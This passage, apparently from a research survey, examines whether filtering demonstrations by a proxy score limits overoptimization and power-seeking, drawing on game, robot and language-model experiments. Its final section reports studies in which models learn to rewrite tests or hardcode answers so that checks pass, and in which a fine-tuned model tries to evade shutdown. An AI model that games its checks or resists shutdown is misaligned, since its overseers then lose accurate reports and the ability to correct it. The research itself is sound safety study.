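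Filtering may also make copying errors more likely. It shrinks the training set and may leave fewer examples of people recovering from a mistake, since attempts with mistakes often score badly. A robot that drops an item then has fewer examples of what to do next. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier result that a copying error of ε per action can grow to as much as T²ε over an attempt of T steps. For 20 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that allows up to 0.4 errors per attempt, compared with 0.02 if errors didn't compound. Dropping the worst 10% of recordings probably has little effect on this, unless those recordings contain the recoveries.

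### Filtering as cautious improvement

Russo views filtering more favorably, because exact success conditioning can fail only by changing the policy too little. On this view, a light filter is especially safe but not very useful. If a language model already answers a question correctly 90% of the time, perfectly imitating its correct answers gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.11 from the original model and raises the success rate by the same proportion, about 11%, to 100%.

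This supports the second premise only as far as the score captures the harm. The guarantee also assumes exact copying. Russo's bound allows a ten-point error for slightly imperfect copying, which in this example is as large as the entire possible gain. In tasks that involve chance, the bound also grows with the mismatch between the situations in successful recordings and those the new policy encounters. Russo leaves the other effects of limited data and imperfect models to future work, so the theory doesn't settle the dispute over what a network learns from filtered examples.

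### Power-seeking under a quantilizer

A more pessimistic argument is that limiting optimization doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, and a player who maximizes value survives under four of them. Surviving is the better choice under most goals because it keeps more outcomes available, which is roughly what the paper means by power.

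Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for retargetable decision rules, not just for maximization. A rule is retargetable if rearranging the values of the outcomes can redirect its choice from a smaller set of options to a larger one. They show that best-of-k, quantilizers, and rules that accept anything above a threshold are all retargetable. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many arrangements of the values favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

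However, their proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely before selection. A player who picks at random among death, the cherry and the apple already survives two-thirds of the time, whatever the goal. Human demonstrators almost never choose some of the options that would give them the most power, so their base distribution is not uniform.

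With a human base policy, the cap on the density ratio limits how common power-seeking can become after filtering. If the filter keeps the best half of attempts, power-seeking attempts could become a majority only if they made up more than a quarter of the original data. If it keeps the best 90%, they would have to make up more than 45%. This argument covers exact imitation of whole attempts in tasks without luck. It doesn't cover a learner that generalizes badly.

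The theorem is also about most goals, whereas the warehouse has one particular score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that these results describe tendencies across possible goals and establish nothing about any fixed agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the idea, but argues that it is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A packing robot has no such chance, but a general-purpose agent with access to money and computers might come closer.

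A light filter is also hard to retarget. Whatever the company decides to score, keeping 90% of the attempts shifts at most 10% of the probability from some behaviours to others. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful method can teach a system many different tasks. A company that seeks large changes in behaviour, through a stricter threshold or repeated rounds, gives up some of this protection.

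## Experiments in games and robotics

Carey ran the most direct test of filtered imitation under a flawed score. Carey ranked human play in three simulated games by proxy scores that were deliberately wrong, then trained agents to imitate the best half, quarter, tenth and hundredth of each set. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach a flag on the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball. For comparison, Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize each proxy.

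| Game | Human attempts | Proxy score | What the full optimizer did | True score of the filtered clones, compared with plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is at each moment | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | leaned forward and fell over | much better for the top 1%, otherwise about the same |
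| Video Pinball | 380 | in-game score | trapped the ball between the bumpers | somewhat worse |

All three optimizers got high proxy scores but low true scores, and the filtered clones got higher true scores than the optimizers in every game. Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines therefore holds for the optimizers, but holds for plain imitation only in Hopper.

These results don't match the theory well. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers requires an upper limit on the hidden reward. Only pinball has such a limit, yet the best result came in Hopper. One reason is that the guarantee is a lower bound for the worst possible hidden reward, while each game has only one hidden reward. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the filter selected better hopping. The proxy was misleading only for behaviour far outside the human range, and only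 the optimizer found such behaviour.

In pinball, the filter may not have influenced the policy. As the filter tightened, the clones' proxy scores rose in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in pinball. If stricter selection on the in-game score doesn't raise that score, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the selection is safe. The strictest filter applied 6.6 bits of selection and left about four pinball recordings to train an image-processing network, compared with nine attempts in Mountain Car and 38 in Hopper.

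The experiments were small in other ways too. One person played all the Mountain Car games, two people produced the Hopper data in about four hours, and each result rests on five training runs. The Hopper clones also didn't imitate the players exactly. Players could push each joint forward, backward or not at all, but the clone applied the average of the pushes it predicted. If players pushed a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the clone wouldn't push it at all, and the cap on density ratios doesn't cover that kind of error.

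*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an earlier test in a small grid world with no demonstrators. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while the good tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. An ordinary learning agent and a quantilizing agent observed similar average rewards, but the quantilizer's true reward was much higher, though more variable.

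### Filtering for performance in games

Most later experiments test only whether filtering raises the score. *Decision Transformer* tested percentile behaviour cloning on simulated robots that walk, hop or reach for a target, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. Cloning all the data scored 39.5 on average. Cloning only the top 40%, ranked by the score of the whole attempt, scored 49.4 (1.3 bits of selection), the top 25% scored 52.7 (2 bits) and the top 10% scored 56.7 (3.3 bits).

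Nearly all of that gain came from half of the datasets, which contained everything an agent had done while it was still learning, from early failures to later successes. On these, the results in *Decision Transformer* average 18.6 without a filter and 53.7 with the top tenth. The other datasets came from a single agent of fixed, middling ability, and on them the average fell from 60.7 to 59.7. The filter applied 3.3 bits of selection in both cases, but when one policy produces all the attempts, much of the difference between a good attempt and a bad one is luck. Omori and colleagues found a similar pattern with a top-tenth filter, which raised the average from 14.6 to 69.4 on the learning agents' data but only from 53.9 to 60.8 on the fixed agents' data.

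Filtering can also lower scores sharply when data are scarce. *Decision Transformer* includes a test on four Atari games that used only 1% of an agent's recorded play. Training on just the top tenth of that data, instead of all of it, cut the score in Pong from 85.2 to 2.5 and in Breakout from 138.9 to 28.5, on a scale where a human gamer scores 100. In all four games, plain cloning on the full data did at least as well as any filtered setting.

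Another of its experiments varied the amount of data while keeping the filter equally strict. An agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room, and open a door in a third. The data were random walks, about 3% of which succeeded, so keeping only the successes applied 5 bits of selection. With 1,000 walks, about 31 of them successful, a clone trained only on the successes succeeded in 69.9% of attempts. With 10,000 walks, it succeeded in 95.1%. Clones trained on all the walks succeeded in less than 2% of attempts in both cases.

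Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) show in *AlphaStar Unplugged* that even an enormous dataset can become too small after filtering. They trained models to imitate human play in the strategy game StarCraft II and tested each one against a strong built-in opponent. The training data consisted of 2.8 million recordings, each showing one player's side of a game, and all the players were already in the top 22%.

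| Training data | Recordings | Selection from the full set | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,776,466 | 0 bits | 84% |
| Top-tier players | 64,894 | 5.4 bits | 65% |
| Top-tier players' wins | 32,447 | 6.4 bits | 51% |
| Everything, then fine-tuning on wins by a slightly higher tier | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 7 bits in the second stage | 89% |

Here the first filter ranks demonstrators and the second also ranks attempts. The game's matchmaking system pairs players of similar rating, so winning is only weak evidence of skill, and filtering on wins discards half the data for little benefit. The two-stage scheme works better because the model first learns how the game works from all players and then shifts towards imitating the best ones. Nobody measured how much of the second stage's 7 bits the final policy absorbed.

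The comparison is also a little unfair to filtering. Mathieu and colleagues gave the model each player's rating as an input during training and set that rating to the highest value for the tests, so the model trained on everything could already favour the style of top players without discarding anyone's games. They trained only one model per setting because of the cost.

### Curating robot demonstrations

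In robotics, designers mostly filter whole demonstrations, and the simplest filter keeps only the successful ones. Besides the cube-lifting task, Omori and colleagues tested this filter on a can-moving task, using attempts by half-trained software agents, and the success rate nearly doubled. Filtering can fail to help when the data is better. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) found that cloning the top 50% to 90% of attempts did no better than cloning them all on four real-robot tasks. In three of those tasks, 90% of the attempts were already good.

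In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) started with demonstrations that had all succeeded, but some techniques that work for a person, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, are hard for a robot to copy. Their method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy to imitate all the demonstrations and runs it. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's successes from its failures, drops the demonstrations that resemble the failures, and trains a new policy on the rest. Fewer than 100 trial runs can be enough.

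Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 40 points on four real-robot tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from zero to 20%. When the task was picking up a strawberry, the filter mostly removed demonstrations that approached from above, which a person sorting the recordings might well have kept.

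Two studies filter by smoothness, because skilled people tend to move smoothly while beginners jerk and correct themselves. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) uses two measures, one based on the frequencies in the motion and the other on its distance from a smoothed version of the path. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) uses another frequency measure, which takes about ten seconds to rank a dataset. The table gives one or two results from each study, and every filter in it keeps or drops whole attempts.

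| Study and task | What the filter keeps | Share kept | Bits | Result without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omori and colleagues, moving a can | successes | 18% | 2.4 | 45% → 84% |
| *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, pick and place | highest scores | 50% | 1 | score of 0.82 → 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues, nut onto a square peg | what the robot can copy reliably | 33–84% | 0.3–1.6 | 80% → 94% |
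| Kulkarni and colleagues, two-armed transport | smoothest | 17% | 2.6 | 39% → 55% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, pushing a real block | smoothest | 50% | 1 | 68% → 88% |
| Sojib and colleagues, average of eight simulated tests | smoothest | 50% | 1 | 58% → 74% |
| Sojib and colleagues, opening a real microwave | smoothest | 60% | 0.7 | 15% → 38% |

The gain depends more on how much the demonstrators differ in skill and how bad the worst ones are than on the number of bits, which predicts it poorly. The eight simulated tests show this. Half of them used the six graded operators from the dataset of Mandlekar and colleagues, and the other half used 15 non-experts. Dropping the less smooth half raised success from about 91% to 94% for the graded operators and from 25% to 55% for the non-experts. A filter based on human labels of each person's skill did no better, at 93% and 50%. The microwave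 demonstrations came from five residents of a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, who each gave 15 to 20.

Selecting skilled operators and then selecting among their demonstrations can help a little more than selecting operators alone. On the square-peg task, Kulkarni and colleagues got 76% with demonstrations from all six graded operators, 78% with those from the best two, and 82% with the smoother half of those two operators' demonstrations. Keeping the smoothest sixth of everyone's demonstrations gave at most 75%.

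The block-pushing experiment also included a control that most of these studies lack, a policy trained on a random half of the demonstrations. It scored 59%, compared with 68% for the full set and 88% for the smoothest half. Halving the data at random therefore lowered the score by about nine points, and using the smoothest half instead of a random one raised it by 29. These figures are rough, since each policy had only 25 trials. They still explain how a filter can select better behaviour and produce a worse policy when the loss from having less data outweighs the gain from selection, as probably happened in Atari.

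Filtering out parts of a demonstration loses less data than dropping the whole demonstration. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) divided each demonstration into subtasks and removed those that looked least like the same subtask in good demonstrations. A real robot had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close the drawer, after training on 40 good demonstrations and 20 with deliberate mistakes. It succeeded 15% of the time with the full set, 15% with the 20 bad demonstrations dropped (0.6 bits), and 70% with the subtask filter. The difference may be partly noise, since an automatic filter on whole demonstrations reached 45%, and in simulation the subtask filter averaged 73%, against 71% for dropping the bad demonstrations whole.

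In one of those simulations, the best setting removed 40 of about 140 subtasks. That is only half a bit per subtask, or about one bit over a two-step attempt, so multiplying density ratios across steps makes little difference here.

### What a success rate leaves out

Carey could see the difference between proxy and true value because the experiment recorded both. Most of the performance studies filter data by success or score and then evaluate the policy by the same measure. If a robot scraped the table every time it succeeded, Demo-SCORE would still count those attempts as successes, both when selecting the data and when testing the policy.

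The smoothness studies are a partial exception, because they filter on one quantity and test another. They show that moderate selection on a proxy can improve a goal that the proxy does not measure. Smoothness is a favourable choice of proxy, backed by decades of research on human movement, but filtering on it can still lower success. On a tool-hanging task, one of the two measures used by Kulkarni and colleagues raised success from 63% to 71%, and the other lowered it to 58%. They also warn that a filter may penalize abrupt movements that a task needs. Neither study counted collisions or damage.

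Other convenient filters could have a more obvious side effect. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that cloning human demonstrations worked best on the sets with the shortest recordings. A designer might reasonably use short duration as a sign of quality, but filtering on it would also favour hurried demonstrations.

Recent safety tests suggest that success rates can hide safety violations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), imitation policies on a real robot succeeded about 80% of the time but broke a safety constraint in every attempt. A safeguard that intervened while the robot was moving removed the violations in those tests without lowering the success rate. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies that follow written instructions, and 70.84% of their successful attempts violated a safety requirement. Safety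 reminders helped only slightly.

Those unsafe successes were 23.90% of all attempts, which implies a success rate of about 34%. If a developer trained the next model only on the successes, the filter would apply about 1.6 bits of selection, and unsafe successes would rise from 24% of all attempts to 71% of those kept. The overall rate of violations might still fall, because the filter also removes failures, which can be even less safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores every attempt for both success and safety, found that failed attempts broke safety rules far more often than successful ones.

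These three studies measured existing policies and didn't retrain them on filtered attempts. Because the attempts are already scored for both success and safety, the missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would clone one policy from all the attempts, one from the successes, and one from a random subset as large as the set of successes, then count each policy's safety violations.

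## Experiments with language models: proxy score against true quality

Language-model experiments can measure the gap between proxy score and true value, which most of the robot studies did not measure, because researchers can treat a large reward model's scores as the true value. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Researchers use the large "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then train a weaker reward model on those labels to serve as the proxy. They then select answers by proxy score, more and more strictly, and plot the gold score against KL divergence from the base model.

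In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for later experiments. Their gold scorer had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They raised the proxy score with best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

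One test question was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold scorer rated this at 0.55, above the sponge, so it evidently makes mistakes too. These experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold scorer, so they miss any gap between the gold scorer and what people want.

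### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score over the base model:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β d)

PPO: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. Both differ between the methods. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and also matched the results of a new test with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

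By these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from PPO falls to zero at e times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of the method's own peak | Share of peak gain left, best-of-n | Share of peak gain left, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
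| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

PPO also needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, so a KL budget at which PPO is still improving may put best-of-n well past its best point. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the base model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step modifies the policy from the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy also add divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

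The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak gold score.

The gold score declined more gently with a larger proxy model. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

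They also used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit of training a new proxy on fresh labels between rounds. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, splitting a run into k rounds adds β d ln k to the gold score. A single round raises the gold score by β d at its peak, so four rounds over the same total distance would raise it by about 2.4 times as much. They didn't test this prediction.

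### How much more preference data helps

The PPO formula also describes methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and got half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exploits, didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

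Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons, of which a share p of the compared answers is relevant to any given prompt. No policy with a KL budget of K nats can then gain more than

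σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Beyond a certain budget, the data become the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that happens at 6.4 nats.

The experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of labels, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold gain rose almost linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, though a fit to ln M was almost as good, at 0.990. Under either fit, adding labels brings small returns. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in labels would raise it by only about 40%.

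The same form fitted both best-of-n and exponential weighting, the exact optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization. But Aouad and colleagues computed both by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and did not train a policy.

### Remedies for best-of-n

Overoptimization can occur without any training, whenever a deployed system samples several answers and selects one by proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting selection to the strength at which true reward is highest. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates this strength from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-n, this is the temperature at which proxy rank and true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers.

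In one test, the proxy matched the true reward except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where it fell as the true reward rose. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. True reward peaked in a similar way with small trained proxies. When a proxy disagreed with the gold scorer throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

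HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration, which a developer may not have. It also relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it needs a further condition, such as average quality changing direction at most once as proxy rank rises. If good answers cluster both at the median rank and near the 99th percentile, best-of-n can improve, get worse and improve again, as it did on the riddle. A search for the peak could then settle on the wrong one.

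*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that scorer errors limit best-of-n sampling even at the ideal n. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that they include a good answer, but also that they include one the scorer badly overrates. The paper's bound on lost quality has one term for each effect. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, where C is the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio between the good policy one hopes to match and the base model. The second grows as ε√n, where ε is the scorer's typical error on the base model's answers. With the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so reducing the scorer's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the loss by a factor of 100. The paper's alternative, rejection sampling with a chi-squared penalty, reduces the loss by a factor of 1,000 for the same improvement in the scorer.

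The paper compared the two methods using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples per question.

| Change in accuracy from the base model | Best-of-n, 1.4B scorer | Chi-squared, 1.4B scorer | Best-of-n, 7B scorer | Chi-squared, 7B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
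| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Only the GSM8K result with the weak scorer is clearly larger than the statistical noise. The chi-squared method also used a tuned penalty, while best-of-n used a fixed, very large n. Improving the scorer made far more difference than changing the selection rule.

### Choosing which answers to check

A developer can also repair the proxy before optimizing against it. They can pay experts to grade a few answers, then correct the proxy where its scores differ from the experts' grades. But if the proxy overrates something the base model rarely does, a small sample of ordinary answers probably won't contain it.

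In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose drawing the answers from a different distribution. Their method, envelope sampling, considers the optimal policy under a KL penalty for every reward function within a set distance of the current proxy. It gives each answer the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This "envelope" covers whatever the final model might do. In practice, a developer can train a model on the uncorrected proxy, sample from it, and accept its rarer answers more often than its common ones.

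In the main experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A second model graded the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for a physician and graded just eight notes. Another model used these graded notes to rewrite the grading instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writer against the revised grader.

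| | Before training | Checked notes from the base model | Checked notes from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to the stronger model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The envelope helped almost entirely by preventing harm, since quality barely rose above its starting level. Training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An exact filter would need to keep fewer than about one note in 12 to make the invented signs as common as they became in the middle column.

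A second experiment used 58 trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer, and a grader that rewarded agreement. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimization against the grader and 37.7% afterward. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. Here Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimal policy instead of training one. Their guarantees assume that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the proxy, which a developer usually can't verify.

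### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Filtered imitation can perform nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check. In each round of filtering, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trained on the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

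| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Repeated filtering | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtering with density-ratio weights and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain filtering achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the first model and 84% on the second. The improved version nearly matched GRPO, but it is no longer plain imitation because it uses weights and clipping from reinforcement learning.

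Plain filtering falls short mainly in long runs. It learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds and then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves it with fewer new approaches to try. Filtering, like GRPO, is also weak on hard problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that the model may need many samples before one passes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, four samples have about a 4% chance of including a correct answer.

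None of these scores reveals overoptimization, because correctness was both the selection rule and the test. A correct answer can still rest on flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude examine answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct ones. A process reward model, which grades each step, can detect some of these flaws, but policies trained to maximize its score learn to exploit its errors.

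Ye and colleagues therefore use the step grades only as a filter. The model writes more answers than it needs, and the program keeps the correct answers with the best step grades and enough wrong ones to balance them. GRPO then trains the model on these answers, with correctness as the only reward. Dropping the worse-graded half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, reducing their share from 26% to about 18%. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy and reasoning than with strong alternatives. This supports the idea that a flawed score does less damage as a filter than as a reward. One reason may be that keeping half the correct answers can at most double the weight of any one of them in a round, however high its grade.

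### Filtering during pretraining

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had earlier compared filtering, reward-weighted regression and conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They applied each method while a model was first learning to predict text. Text scored lower if it contained toxic language, personal information or badly formatted computer code. Conditional training kept all the text but labelled each passage as good or bad, and users then asked the trained model for good text.

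Conditional training offered the best trade-off between misbehaviour and general ability, and reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. One likely advantage over filtering is that it discards no data. The study also measured the new models' KL divergence from GPT-3 to test their capability, with lower values indicating more capable models. These figures don't show how far each method had moved a model from an unfiltered base policy.

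*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing share of training pipelines combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Which overshoots more at equal divergence

In the curves of Gao and colleagues, best-of-n selection overoptimizes the proxy more than PPO does at equal KL divergence. They calculated the divergence for best-of-n with the formula that gives only an upper bound for language models, so the true difference may be larger. At equal proxy scores, the two methods overoptimize by similar amounts.

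The evidence for filtered imitation is indirect, because neither Gao and colleagues nor their successors trained a model to imitate best-of-n winners and plotted its gold score. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would follow the best-of-n curve, but a real one also makes errors that add divergence without raising the proxy score, which would move it towards PPO's curve.

The disadvantage at equal divergence probably arises because PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently, not because reinforcement learning inherently overshoots less. The exact optimum under a KL penalty behaves much like best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues get even closer to this optimum by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adding one. When the scores are percentile ranks, the KL divergence of this rule is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's at the same average score. A reinforcement learning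 algorithm that used divergence more efficiently would therefore probably overshoot about as much as best-of-n.

The answer is tentative because the only measured comparison with a trained reinforcement learning policy used one set of prompts and GPT-3 models from 2022. It is still a reason not to reuse a KL limit for filtering just because it worked for PPO, since the filtered model's true quality could peak long before the model reaches that limit.

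## Experiments on reward hacking learned from filtered data

A model trained on answers filtered by proxy score can pick up habits that the score never measured and carry them over to other tasks. In some experiments, these habits come from hacks that passed the filter. In others, the model learns something undesirable even though every answer in the training set is honest or correct.

### Hacks that pass the filter

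In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle with an easy way to cheat. The model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression that equals a target such as 57. It can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the program that tests the answer. The proxy score is whether the test passes, and the true value is whether the expression solves the original puzzle. A model can hack the score by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

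For training data, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept attempts were hacks. The filter removed so few attempts, applying less than 0.1 bits of selection, that it barely raised the proportion of hacks, but it didn't remove them either.

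The researchers fine-tuned models on these attempts and then ran GRPO with the test result as the main reward. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the puzzles when it always gave its most likely output and 85% with random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked after the fine-tuning, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

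Hacking was still close to zero just after the fine-tuning, so an evaluation at that stage could easily have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning probably needed only a few hacks to build on. Each training step used 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 puzzles. If a model copied the 1.2% rate exactly, about three of those attempts would be hacks, and each would pass the test. A hack with a probability of one in a million would probably never occur in the whole run, which had at most 160,000 attempts.

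The type of hack also suggests that the fine-tuning data influenced what the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target, though the two models also differ in size.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in training sets of 2,000 attempts. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B later reached a hacking rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, but more slowly with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B had reached 60% without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on mostly honest demonstrations may have partly protected it against hacking.

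Removing every hack before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. Removing 1.2% of the data is a filter of only about 0.02 bits. The filter requires checking the true value, but only once and on a fixed dataset. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also worked. Instructions not to edit the test reduced hacking too, but the stricter version cut honest solutions to zero.

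Filtering for correct answers can keep answers that contain attempts to cheat. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite. The model eventually tried to overwrite the tests in nearly every answer, including those with correct code, which such a filter would keep.

### Hacking on tasks the filter never covered

Models that learned to hack in Countdown-Code also cheated more often on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles, the share it flagged rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models cheated by writing the answers to the visible tests into their code instead of rewriting the tests, as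 they had on the puzzles.

A 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo had already shown that repeated filtering alone can have this effect. In each of 15 rounds of expert iteration, the researchers sampled five answers to each of 400 questions and fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest proxy score. The questions came from four datasets that rewarded behaviour such as telling people what they already believed. On four other datasets, used only for testing, reward hacking became 2.6 times as common on average. The increase ranged from one percentage point on an email task to 19 points on a task of choosing between two pieces of code. The model also reasoned more often about how its answers would be graded.

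Filtering out harmful content doesn't necessarily prevent harmful generalization. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) created 1,073 conversations in which an assistant games a stated criterion on a low-stakes task. A judge model removed harmful or dishonest content. After fine-tuning on the rest, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* similarly found that fine-tuning on hacks that cause minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking causes serious harm. However, all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure.

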